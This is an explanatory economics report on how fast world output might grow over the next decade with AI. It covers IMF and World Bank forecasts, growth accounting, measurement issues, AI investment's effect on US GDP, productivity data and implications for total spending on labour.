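# How fast the world economy could grow over the next decade with AI, and what that means for total spending on labour

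## What does a growth forecast measure, and how much do small differences matter over ten years?

World output is the value, adjusted for inflation, of all the final goods and services the world produces in a year. It is also called gross world product or world GDP (gross domestic product, summed over all countries). Only final goods and services are included, to avoid double counting. A loaf of bread counts, but the flour the baker bought does not, because the price of the loaf already covers it. In recent years world output has grown by about three per cent a year.

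There is wide disagreement about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will change that rate. The most cautious estimate in the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) is that AI will add 0.07 of a percentage point a year to productivity growth in the United States over roughly a decade. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) judged it plausible but far from certain that world output will be growing by more than 30 per cent a year at some point before 2100. The disagreement also matters for pay, because what employers spend on human work depends on how much the economy produces and on the share that goes to workers. AI could push output and the workers' share in opposite directions.

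Some of the disagreement is real. Some of it comes from forecasters measuring different things.

### Real growth, and two ways of adding up countries

Growth forecasts are nearly always forecasts of real growth, which is the change in output after statisticians remove the change in prices. Nominal growth is the change in the value of output measured at each year's prices. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026) puts world output at $118.2 trillion in 2025 and $126.3 trillion in 2026, a nominal rise of 6.9 per cent. Real growth on the same basis is 2.6 per cent, and the rest comes from higher prices and changes in the value of the dollar.

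Adding up output across countries is harder, because they keep their accounts in different currencies. One way is to convert everything into dollars at market exchange rates. The other is to use purchasing-power parity (PPP), the exchange rate at which a sum of money would buy the same goods in both countries. In the example Callen (2018) gives in *Purchasing Power Parity*, a hamburger costs £2 in London and $4 in New York, so the implied rate is two dollars to the pound, whatever the market rate is. Haircuts, rents and bus fares are cheap in poor countries, so a dollar changed at the market rate buys more there than in the US. Callen estimates that the two rates differ by a factor of two to four for many emerging and developing countries, while the gap is small for rich ones.

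Measuring output at PPP raises the world growth rate because poorer countries have been growing faster and PPP gives them more weight. In a world of two countries, a rich one with output of $80 trillion growing at 2 per cent and a poor one with output of $20 trillion growing at 6 per cent, world growth at market rates is 2.8 per cent. If prices in the poor country are half those in the rich one, its output at PPP is $40 trillion, its weight rises from a fifth to a third, and world growth is 3.3 per cent, even though neither country has produced anything more.

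The real gap is about the same size. The IMF projects world growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026 with PPP weights and 2.6 per cent at market exchange rates, and 3.1 and 2.4 per cent in 2031. Its headline figure uses PPP weights, whereas the June edition of the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) leads with growth at market exchange rates, which is 2.5 per cent for 2026. The World Bank's figure with PPP weights is 2.9 per cent, so most of the difference between the two headline figures for 2026 comes from the choice of weights.

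Over ten years, this choice makes a bigger difference to output than some estimates of AI's entire effect. Growth of 3.1 per cent a year for a decade raises output by 36 per cent, while growth of 2.4 per cent raises it by 27 per cent, a gap of 9 percentage points. The World Bank collected estimates of how much AI could add to annual growth, and their midpoint, 0.6 percentage points, would raise output by about 6 per cent over the same period.

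Callen recommends market rates for financial flows, while economists often prefer PPP for comparing real output and living standards. PPP rates are harder to measure because they rely on large, infrequent price surveys, with estimates for the years in between. Market rates are the natural choice for money that employers actually pay out, such as the world's wage bill in dollars.

### Where growth comes from

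Economists split growth into its sources with one line of arithmetic, which they call growth accounting:

output growth = TFP growth + (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour)

Capital here means machines, buildings and software, and labour means hours of work. The shares are the fractions of income that go to each. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists measure its growth as the output growth left over after accounting for added capital and labour, so it includes the effects of better technology and better management, as well as measurement errors.

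Suppose capital's share is one-third, a common assumption, and labour's is two-thirds. If capital grows by 3 per cent, labour by 1 per cent and TFP by 0.8 per cent, output grows by 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.8, or 2.5 per cent. These made-up numbers are not far from the world's. The World Bank expects potential growth, the fastest rate an economy can keep up without raising inflation, to average about 2.2 per cent a year worldwide in the 2020s, with TFP contributing about 0.8 points. In the 2000s potential growth averaged 3.6 per cent, with TFP contributing 1.4 points. If labour and capital together kept contributing 1.4 points, as they do now, growth of 5 per cent would need TFP to grow by 3.6 per cent a year, more than four times its present rate.

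That last sum is a little too pessimistic, because higher productivity makes new machines worth buying, so capital grows too. If capital eventually grows as fast as output, the formula implies that each extra point of TFP growth yields 1.5 points of output growth (one divided by labour's two-thirds). The World Bank's scenarios leave this effect out, so each extra point of TFP growth adds only one point to output growth. Other economists publish their results as labour productivity, meaning output per hour worked, and the World Bank had to assume a capital share to convert some of those figures into TFP. A prediction that AI will add "one point" therefore means different things depending on whether it refers to TFP, labour productivity or output.

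### What compounding does

Growth builds on earlier growth. At a rate *g*, output after ten years is (1 + *g*)¹⁰ times its starting level.

| Growth per year | Years for output to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 1.34 |
| 5% | 14 | 1.63 |
| 15% | 5 | 4.05 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that people tend to expect growth to be linear. At low rates, this causes only a small error. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would be 30 per cent larger after ten years on a linear estimate, and 34 per cent larger with compounding. At 30 per cent a year, the linear estimate gives an economy four times its original size, while compounding makes it nearly fourteen times as large.

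Small differences in growth also add up over ten years. World output was $118 trillion in 2025. At constant prices, ten years of 3 per cent growth would raise it to about $159 trillion, and ten years of 4 per cent growth to about $175 trillion. The extra percentage point, which would barely stand out in a single year's statistics, would make annual output about $16 trillion higher in 2035.

Three per cent is the obvious baseline, though it is slightly low by past standards. World output has grown by roughly three and a half per cent a year on average since 1960. The IMF's average for 2000–2019 is 3.7 per cent, according to NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth*. In January 2026 the World Bank thought the 2020s were on course to be the weakest decade for growth since the 1960s, according to investingLive's *World Bank lifts global growth outlook but warns of weakest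 decade* (2026).

Five per cent is useful because it is near the upper limit of what most economists have thought possible. It is roughly the pace of the post-war boom. In the most thorough survey of long-run growth that Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average up to 2100. Total output grows somewhat faster than output per person when population is rising. The survey's organisers did not mention advanced AI, so few respondents had reason to consider it.

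Davidson defined explosive growth as 30 per cent a year. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had earlier defined "transformative" AI by growth of 20 to 30 per cent, about ten times the current rate. A tenfold jump has some precedent. By Davidson's figures, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, then a few hundred to reach 3 per cent. Some growth models also produce such rates once machines can replace workers at nearly every task.

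### A higher level or a faster rate

All the rates in the table describe growth regimes, periods of many years in which output grows at roughly one rate, rather than single good years. On the IMF's figures, for example, world output grew by 6.7 per cent in 2021, but it had shrunk by 2.7 per cent in 2020, so growth over the two years averaged only 1.9 per cent a year.

AI could produce a longer illusion of the same kind. Suppose it makes the whole economy 10 per cent more productive, once, and firms take ten years to adopt it. Growth would be about one percentage point higher for those ten years and then return to its old rate, while output would stay 10 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. This is a level effect. AI would have a growth effect if it raised the growth rate by one point permanently, say by speeding up research year after year. Output would again be about 10 per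 cent higher after ten years, but it would be 21 per cent higher after twenty and 34 per cent higher after thirty.

The two can look identical until 2036, so a decade of good growth figures would not show which one was under way. The speed of adoption makes them even harder to tell apart. If firms took up the same 10 per cent gain in three years instead of ten, growth would run more than three percentage points above normal for those three years, and observers could easily mistake this for a lasting rise in the growth rate.

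According to the World Bank, most US studies of AI assume a one-time boost that arrives over roughly a decade. Because they report it as points of growth per year, readers can easily assume that it continues indefinitely. The World Bank's own scenarios extend the boost beyond a decade, applying the extra productivity growth from 2026 through 2039. At 0.6 of a point a year, this raises the total gain from about 6 per cent to about 9. The World Bank calls the scenarios illustrative upper bounds, which is a fair description of how long they assume the boost lasts.

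### From output to what employers pay for work

Every dollar of output is also somebody's income. The labour share is the fraction of that income which people receive for work, including an estimate for the self-employed. This estimate matters a good deal. A farmer or shopkeeper earns a single sum that pays for both their work and their land or stock, so statisticians have to decide how much of it to count as labour income. The labour share for the whole world is a little over half, lower than the two-thirds that economists often assume in growth accounting for rich countries.

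Total labour spend is everything paid for human work in a year, and there are two ways to reach it:

labour spend = output × labour share = average pay × number of people employed

With output of $118 trillion and a labour share of one-half, the world spent about $59 trillion on labour in 2025. Future spending is this figure multiplied by the growth in output and by the change in the labour share. If output grows by 5 per cent a year for ten years while the labour share falls from 50 to 45 per cent, total spending on labour rises by a factor of 1.63 × 0.9, or 1.47, even though workers receive a smaller share of output.

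If the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year, labour's share of income would have to fall from 50 per cent to below 37 per cent within the decade for workers as a group to be paid less than today. The threshold is 31 per cent with 5 per cent growth, and under 4 per cent with 30 per cent growth.

Even the first of these would be an enormous change by historical standards. Output per hour worldwide rose by 58 per cent between 2004 and 2024, while labour income rose by 53 per cent, according to figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, in UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024). The labour share therefore fell by about 3 per cent, equivalent to a drop from 54 per cent of income to a little over 52. Nearly 40 per cent of the fall came in the pandemic years 2020–2022, according to Human Resources Online's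 *Global labour income share continues to decline*. Until now, output growth has determined almost all of the change in the world's wage bill. AI might change that, though there is no precedent for it in the historical record.

Total labour spend is the number of people in work multiplied by their average pay, so the total alone doesn't show how either has changed. If labour spend is 34 per cent higher, the same number of people could be in work, each earning 34 per cent more. Or a fifth of the jobs could have gone, with those still employed earning 68 per cent more on average.

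### What GDP leaves out

Statisticians build GDP mostly from what people pay for things, so it is a poor guide to the value of what they get free. A free search engine or chatbot adds to GDP through the advertising and subscriptions that fund it, but GDP leaves out its value to users who pay nothing. It also leaves out unpaid work, so childcare counts when a nursery charges for it but not when a parent does it at home. If a household started paying a monthly fee for an AI system to do its paperwork, measured output would rise even if the paperwork were done no better than before.

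A more basic objection is that growth is the wrong goal. O'Neill and colleagues argue that economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, and that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met. Even if they are right, it is still useful to know how fast output will grow, especially because wages are paid out of it.

Quality is the most awkward omission when forecasting AI's effects. When a product improves at the same price, real output rises, but statisticians can record the rise only if they can quantify the improvement. They do this fairly well for computers and much less well for legal advice or medical diagnosis.

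Even with perfect records of price and quality, measured growth depends on which year's prices statisticians use. When some things become vastly cheaper, that choice can affect the result more than anything else. Suppose an economy always spends 5 per cent of its income on computing. Each year the price of computing halves and the quantity doubles, and nothing else changes. Valued at the first year's prices, output after ten years is 52 times as large, because there is about a thousand times as much computing, all counted at its original high price. If statisticians update the prices every year, as most rich countries now do, output is only 1.4 times as large, or about 3.5 per cent growth a year.

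## What do official forecasts expect for the world economy, and how wrong have such forecasts been?

In October 2026 the IMF estimated that world output grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025, and forecast growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, as Business Standard (2026) reported. These figures weight countries by their output at purchasing power parity. A war is slowing the world economy while an investment boom is supporting it, so the forecast depends on what the IMF assumes about each.

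The war that the United States and Israel are fighting against Iran has closed the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The IMF assumes that the strait will reopen in March 2027 and that shipping will be broadly back to normal by October 2027, according to Global Times (2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts the average oil price at about $96 a barrel in 2026 and $87 in 2027. The IMF also assumes that the boom in demand for chips, data centres and other AI hardware will moderate, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

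Part of the faster growth in 2027 is recovery from a fall in output in the Middle East and Central Asia. The IMF expects the region to shrink in 2026, with output falling by about 16 per cent each in Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar, and then to grow by 6.3 per cent in 2027. Among the largest economies, it forecasts steady growth of 2.3 per cent in the US and 7 per cent in India, and expects growth in China to slow from 4.5 to 4.0 per cent.

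The forecasts for these two years have moved surprisingly little.

| IMF forecast published in | World growth in 2026 | World growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| January 2026 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| April 2026 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| July 2026 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| October 2026 | 3.1% | 3.4% |

This stability is partly luck, because the IMF's April forecast underestimated both the war and the world's ability to cope with it, and the two errors roughly cancelled. The IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), published that month, assumed that the war would last only a few more weeks and that oil would average $82 a barrel in 2026. Its adverse scenario had oil at about $100 and world growth falling to 2.5 per cent. Oil has turned out much closer to the adverse scenario, yet the IMF's growth forecast is back at 3.1 per cent. In October the IMF estimated that closing the strait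 would have cut growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if nothing else had changed. Rerouting oil, producing more elsewhere and drawing down stocks reduced the loss to about 0.3 points, and spending on AI hardware made up for some of the rest.

Other institutions, including the World Bank, forecast similar growth. Before the war, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, expected growth of 2.9 per cent in 2026 (*Economic Outlook*, December 2025). The United Nations expected 2.7 per cent at market exchange rates (*World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026*, January 2026).

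### How economists forecast growth five years ahead

In its April outlook, the IMF forecast average world growth of 3.1 per cent a year for 2028–31. Six months earlier, it had forecast 3.2 per cent a year for 2027–30. Both figures are well below the 2000–19 average of 3.7 per cent. In October the IMF again called medium-term prospects "lackluster", according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026).

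If growth followed the October forecast for 2026 and 2027 and then stayed at 3.1 per cent, world output would be about 20 per cent higher in 2031 than in 2025, and 36 per cent higher in 2035. At the 2000–19 growth rate, output would be 44 per cent higher in 2035.

The IMF builds its world forecast from the bottom up, adding together separate forecasts for individual countries. A forecast for next year depends on things like interest rates, government budgets and oil prices. Five years out, most of these have faded, so forecasters generally assume that an economy will be growing at its potential rate. They estimate this from the three sources of growth in the growth-accounting formula:

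- **Labour.** Most of the people who will be working in 2031 are already adults, so population figures give a good idea of how many people of working age there will be. Forecasters then allow for the share who will want jobs, for normal unemployment and for hours worked.
- **Capital.** They start with today's machines, buildings and software, subtract what will wear out and add expected investment.
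- **Trend productivity.** They smooth out the ups and downs in past TFP growth and project the trend forward, often letting it drift back towards a long-run average.

The third estimate, productivity, is the weakest. Forecasters can't count future productivity as they can future workers, so they mostly assume that the future will resemble some period of the past. For the US, the IMF expects today's strong productivity growth to fade gradually to historical norms. An economist who expected AI to keep it high would need to change only that assumption to get a higher growth forecast.

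Ageing lowers growth through the first source. Suppose a country's workforce has been growing by 1 per cent a year and begins to shrink by 0.5 per cent a year. If labour's share of income is two-thirds, growth falls by one percentage point straight away. The loss eventually reaches about 1.5 points, because firms with fewer workers need fewer new machines.

A poor country can raise its productivity quickly by adopting methods that rich countries already use. This opportunity shrinks as the country catches up, so its growth slows even if nothing goes wrong. In a simple model, a country closes 2 per cent of its remaining productivity gap (measured in logarithms) with the most productive economies each year. This adds 2.8 percentage points a year to its productivity growth when it is a quarter as productive as they are, 1.4 points when it is half as productive, and about 0.6 points when it is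 three-quarters as productive.

The IMF expects China's growth to fall from 5 per cent in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2027, and blames a shrinking workforce, slower productivity growth, lower returns on investment and a long housing slump. China produces about a fifth of world output at purchasing power parity, so this drop would take about 0.2 percentage points off world growth. The IMF names China's slowdown as the main reason it expects the world to grow more slowly than in 2000–19, though it also expects slower growth in North America, Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and much of the rest of Asia.

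In an earlier study, the IMF attributed more of the slowdown to productivity. Money and workers were increasingly stuck in the wrong firms, according to Textalks' *Global economic growth to reach 2.8% by 2030 says IMF*, and ageing and weak business investment slowed growth further. The IMF then expected growth of only 2.8 per cent by 2030 unless governments made major reforms. Its latest forecast for those years is about 0.3 percentage points higher.

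Trade barriers could slow growth further. According to estimates cited by the IMF, world output would be 0.3 to 7 per cent lower after ten years if world trade split into rival blocs.

Few official projections reach 2035, but the OECD's *Long-term scenarios* (Guillemette and Château, 2023) projects output to 2060 for the OECD and the G20 group of large economies. In this projection, trend growth in these countries falls from about 3 per cent before the pandemic to 1.7 per cent in 2060, mainly because the large emerging economies slow down.

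### What the official forecasts assume about AI

The IMF's forecasts include firms' spending on AI but hardly any of the productivity gains that AI might bring. Building a data centre adds to output in the year of construction, whether or not anyone makes good use of it afterwards. The IMF's April forecast left out AI's direct effects on productivity because adoption was still modest in many industries. In October the IMF said it "remains to be seen" whether the surge in demand would lead to faster productivity growth.

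The IMF's medium-term figure is therefore close to a projection of productivity without AI. This makes it a useful baseline for measuring AI's effects, but a less useful forecast of what will happen, unless those effects turn out to be very small.

The IMF covers other possibilities in separate scenarios. Its April outlook estimated that faster AI adoption could raise world growth by up to 0.3 percentage points in the near term, and by between 0.1 and 0.8 points in the medium term. If the largest of these gains lasted ten years, growth would be 3.9 per cent a year rather than 3.1, and output would end up 8 per cent higher. The IMF's more detailed scenarios cover shorter periods.

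| IMF scenario | Published | Effect on world output, compared with the main forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US firms invest more in AI | April 2026 | 0.3% higher in 2026–27 |
| Faster adoption and more investment | October 2026 | 0.6% higher by 2029 |
| AI disappoints, investment falls | October 2026 | up to 0.4% lower by 2028 |
| AI disappoints, and markets fall too | April 2026 | 1.2% lower in 2026 |
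| AI disappoints, and markets fall too | October 2026 | 1.1% lower by 2028 |

An extra 0.6 per cent of output by 2029 adds only about 0.2 percentage points to growth each year, and most of the gain is in the US and China. In the April scenario, US output rises by only 0.5 per cent by 2027, even though investment rises by 2 to 4 per cent, because American firms buy so much of their AI hardware from Asia.

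The losses are larger because share prices would also fall. In April the IMF considered a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI and US share prices fall by 20 per cent, about half as much as when the dot-com bubble burst in the early 2000s. Lower investment in technology would directly reduce world output by only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. Most of the damage would come afterwards, as households that had lost money on shares spent less and nervous lenders charged firms and governments higher interest rates.

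These scenarios cover a fairly narrow range of outcomes, in which the present boom goes somewhat better or worse than expected over the next few years. None of them includes AI that could do most jobs. Even the largest gain would leave world growth below 4 per cent, but this follows from the IMF's assumptions and is not evidence that faster growth is impossible.

The same is true of the World Bank's longer scenarios, which simply add a fixed amount to productivity growth each year.

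### How far off have past forecasts been?

The IMF has underestimated the next year's growth in every annual forecast since 2023, according to The Korea Times' *Governments can't take their resilience for granted* (2026). The IMF's October forecasts were 2.9 per cent for 2024 and 3.2 per cent for 2025. World growth averaged 3.5 per cent over those two years, so the forecasts were too low by an average of nearly half a percentage point.

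These errors are modest, but they came in years without a world recession. In October 2019 the IMF forecast growth of 3.4 per cent for 2020, which the pandemic made about six points too high. In October 2020 it forecast 5.2 per cent for 2021, which was 1.5 points too low. Economists could not have been expected to foresee the pandemic, but a ten-year forecast has to allow for surprises, since most decades contain at least one.

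Forecasts for five years ahead, by contrast, have often been too high. In 2011 the IMF expected the world economy to be growing by more than 4.5 per cent a year by 2016, but it grew by only a little over 3 per cent that year. The IMF had expected too much of the early recovery from the financial crisis and of China's very fast growth to last. If growth fell 1.3 percentage points short of the forecast every year for a decade, output would end up about 12 per cent below the forecast.

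For a ten-year forecast, a mistake about the trend matters much more than a mistake about any single year. Suppose forecasts typically miss a year's growth by 1.5 percentage points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the errors are unrelated from year to year. Over ten years the errors partly cancel, and the typical error in average growth is 1.5 divided by the square root of ten, or about 0.5 points. A one-point mistake about the trend repeats every year, so average growth is wrong by a full point, and after ten years the level of output is wrong by about 10 per cent.

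The IMF publishes estimates of uncertainty for the years up to 2031. Its economists run many combinations of past shocks to the world economy through a model to produce a range of possible growth rates. In April they gave extra weight to bad years, especially the oil crises of the 1970s, and found a 25 per cent chance that world growth in 2026 would be below 2 per cent. Growth has been that low in only four years since 1980, or about one in eleven.

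It was reasonable to put the odds higher than usual because a war was under way. But the method only recombines and reweights past shocks, so it cannot capture the effects of a technology unlike any in the data.

### The range for ten years without AI

In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) asked experts how fast output per person would grow up to 2100, and compared the answers with a statistical forecast. This was the survey in which every expert thought average growth above 5 per cent unlikely. The authors' central estimate for the world was 2.1 per cent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. (The standard deviation measures how spread out the possibilities are. If they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them are within one standard deviation of the middle.)

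Adding population growth, now about 0.8 per cent a year, gives a central estimate for total output growth of 2.9 per cent a year over ten years. Assuming a bell curve, the 80 per cent credible interval is 1.5 to 4.3 per cent a year.

| | Growth per year | Output after ten years (start = 1) | World output in 2035, at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of 80% interval | 1.5% | 1.16 | $137 trillion |
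| Central estimate | 2.9% | 1.33 | $157 trillion |
| High end of 80% interval | 4.3% | 1.52 | $180 trillion |

The conversion is rough because the survey asked about an average over ninety years. The range for a single decade could be wider, because booms and recessions have less time to cancel out, or narrower, because the underlying trend has less time to change. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

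During the post-war boom, world output grew by about 5 per cent a year, which is above the range. But population was growing by nearly 2 per cent a year, so output per person grew by only about 3 per cent, well inside the experts' range. With today's population growth, output per person would have to grow by more than 4 per cent a year for world output to grow by 5 per cent again.

Even without AI, the difference between a good decade and a bad one is about $43 trillion of annual world output by 2035. The World Bank's midpoint estimate of AI's effect, about 6 per cent, is worth roughly $9 trillion. An effect of that size could be real but impossible to see in the world total, because ordinary variation in growth would obscure it.

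*An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022) forecasts output per person with statistics alone, using figures for 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. Its model separates slow movements that countries share from those particular to one country or a group of similar countries, then generates many possible paths for all 113 countries over the next hundred years. Modelling the countries together narrows the ranges, because what happened in one country is evidence of what could happen in another. The ranges for a century ahead are still very wide.

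Unlike data that start in 1950, their data cover two world wars and the Great Depression, but not the Industrial Revolution or any other time when the world's growth rate rose tenfold.

### Can data from one growth regime give the odds of another?

Statistical methods can be good at describing variation within a growth regime but give almost no information about the chance of leaving it. If we treat the range above as a bell curve with a mean of 2.9 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the chance that growth will average more than 5 per cent over the decade is about 3 per cent. On the same curve, the chance that it will average more than 30 per cent is a decimal with more than 130 zeros after the point.

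The second number is not credible, because it depends almost entirely on the choice of a bell curve. A common alternative is a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same middle and standard deviation, which makes very extreme results more likely. With this curve, the chance of growth above 5 per cent is still about 3 per cent, but the chance of growth above 30 per cent rises to about one in three million, more than 10¹²⁰ times the bell-curve estimate. World growth since 1950 provides fewer than eight separate decades of data, far too few to tell which curve is right.

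Another method is to count changes of regime in which world growth rose tenfold, instead of using curves. There have been none since 1950. If such a change had a one-in-three chance each decade, the chance of seeing none over that period would be about 5 per cent. The record since 1950 is therefore evidence against odds much above a third per decade, but it is consistent with both 20 per cent and one in a million. Counting from 1900 lowers the upper limit to about a fifth.

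By Davidson's figures, a longer history of ten thousand years contains two tenfold rises. Averaged over that period, they suggest a tiny chance of another in any one decade. But if the gaps between rises have been getting shorter, the next could be due at almost any time. The longer history does not settle the matter either, because two events are too few to show which reading is right.

None of this makes explosive growth likely. It means that the odds have to come from somewhere other than past growth rates, such as evidence about what AI can do and how production would respond. A forecaster can then combine the two:

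chance of a result = (1 − *p*) × its chance in the old regime + *p* × its chance in the new one

Here *p* is the chance that the regime will change. As an illustration, suppose that *p* is 5 per cent and that the new regime means growth of 30 per cent a year for the whole decade. The upper end of the 80 per cent interval rises only slightly, from 4.3 to about 4.7 per cent a year, but average output across all the possibilities rises from 1.3 times its starting level to almost 2 times. A forecaster who published only the interval would therefore leave out the possibility that most affects the average.

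## Is AI already raising growth?

AI can raise growth in two ways, which should appear in different statistics. Firms are spending heavily on data centres, chips and power supplies, and this counts as output straight away. AI can also make workers and firms more productive, which raises how much an economy can produce. Spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising, so a decade of faster growth would have to come mainly from productivity.

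Output in the United States, where much of the spending takes place, rose at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest pace in three years, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). The annual rate in the previous quarter was 2.2 per cent. Output actually rose 1.1 per cent over the three months, and the annual rate shows what growth would be if that pace lasted a full year.

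AI does not explain the whole US boom. Household spending, which makes up more than two-thirds of the US total, grew at an annual rate of 4.2 per cent and contributed nearly 3 percentage points to growth. Business spending on equipment grew at a rate of 21.8 per cent, but imports, including a great deal of AI equipment, subtracted 2.58 points.

### Why imported chips add little to US output

GDP counts only production within a country. In The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026), the economist Hannah Rubinton gives the example of an American shop that buys a sofa from China for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which raises US GDP by roughly the $500 difference.

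Data centres work in much the same way. Chips and other computer equipment make up about three-quarters of the cost, and much of this equipment comes from Asia. Suppose a company builds a data centre in the US for $10 billion and imports all $7.5 billion of its equipment. Statisticians record $10 billion of investment and subtract $7.5 billion of imports, so US GDP rises by $2.5 billion. The other $7.5 billion counts towards the GDP of the countries that made the equipment, so world output rises by the full $10 billion.

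Buying an imported server leaves US GDP unchanged, because statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import. In Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), analysts estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off US growth in the third quarter. The newspaper wrongly concludes from this that AI investment is holding the economy back, because the estimate leaves out the matching investment.

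### How much has AI investment added to growth?

Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US growth in 2025 differ mostly because some subtract imports and others don't. Without subtracting them, some economists credited AI investment with 92 per cent of growth and others with 39 per cent. Among those who did subtract them, Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution at "basically zero" (Tom's Hardware, *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025*), and the analyst Joseph Politano put it at 0.2 percentage points out of total growth of 2.2 per cent.

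The bank TD Securities also found almost no net effect for the year, according to FXStreet's *US GDP*. For the fourth quarter, it estimated that AI investment added 0.7 points to growth and AI-related imports subtracted 1.3, a net loss of about 0.6 points. The two entries should cancel, so the gap probably arose because some equipment arrived before firms had installed it, or went to uses that TD did not count as AI. Investment had outpaced imports in the three previous quarters, so the full-year figure is more reliable.

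The best estimates of AI's direct contribution to US growth in 2025 therefore run from zero to about 0.2 percentage points. They leave out some indirect effects. A few AI companies account for much of the rise in US share prices since early 2024, as S&P Global's *How AI Is Reshaping the Global Economic Outlook* (2026) points out, and households spend more when their wealth rises. But some of the builders, electricians and lenders now working on data centres would otherwise have worked on other projects, so not all of their work adds to growth.

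For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out, so all of the spending counts towards output. The five largest US technology companies may spend as much as $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or about 0.6 per cent of world output. But this spending directly adds to growth only when it increases. A rise of $300 billion in one year would directly add about a quarter of a percentage point to world growth that year, and nothing the following year if spending stayed at the new level.

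Even a quarter of a point may be an overestimate, because part of the extra money pays for higher prices. S&P Global's economists found that semiconductor prices had risen sharply while export volumes had risen only modestly.

The biggest gains go to the countries that make the hardware. Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware, according to Business Standard. The IMF puts their 2026 growth at 10.7 and 3.3 per cent respectively, according to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). Many countries are missing out. The IMF found that 32 economies now produce 95 per cent of world growth, down from 54 in April, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026).

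AI is only part of the reason for that fall. The war has pushed several Gulf economies into deep recession and raised costs for countries that import energy. Shrinking economies lower the net total, so it takes fewer fast-growing ones to reach 95 per cent of it.

### Is output per hour rising faster?

If AI were making the US much more productive, growth in output per hour should be speeding up. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. Output per hour rose much faster over the quarter alone, at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, but quarterly figures are volatile, as Mutikani notes in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*.

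US output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But AI can't explain all of this improvement, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT's release. Productivity growth over the past year has been no faster than the average since 2019.

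None of these figures is final. BLS calculated the 2.1 per cent productivity growth before the Commerce Department raised its estimate of third-quarter output growth from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent. If all the extra output came from businesses outside farming, which make up about three-quarters of the economy, and the estimate of hours worked didn't change, productivity growth over the year would be about 2.4 per cent. The upward revision to investment came mostly from new data on software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026).

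BLS also revises its estimates of hours worked. In March 2026 it lowered them for most of 2024 and 2025 without changing its estimates of output. Together with data for a new quarter, this raised estimated average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. An AI effect of 0.2 percentage points would be no bigger than that change.

Signs that AI is raising growth may be clearer in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 per cent for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). That was about 6 percentage points above the sector's average since 2010 of 7.7 per cent.

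The sector has 1.8 per cent of US jobs, but its workers produce about four times as much as the average worker, so it accounts for roughly 7 per cent of output. Six extra percentage points of growth in 7 per cent of the economy would raise national productivity growth by about 0.4 points, which is more than many forecasts of AI's entire effect.

However, much of this could come from producing AI services rather than using them. A data centre employs few people, so filling it with more chips and renting them out raises output per worker sharply, even if no customer works any faster. To separate the two, economists need figures for total factor productivity, which account for the added capital.

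### From faster coding to a larger economy

Studies of individual tasks find much larger gains than appear in the national figures. Programming is a good test because developers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code was not simply worse, but weaker evidence that the developers produced twice as much value, because people who have to double a count can split one large change into two small ones.

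Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

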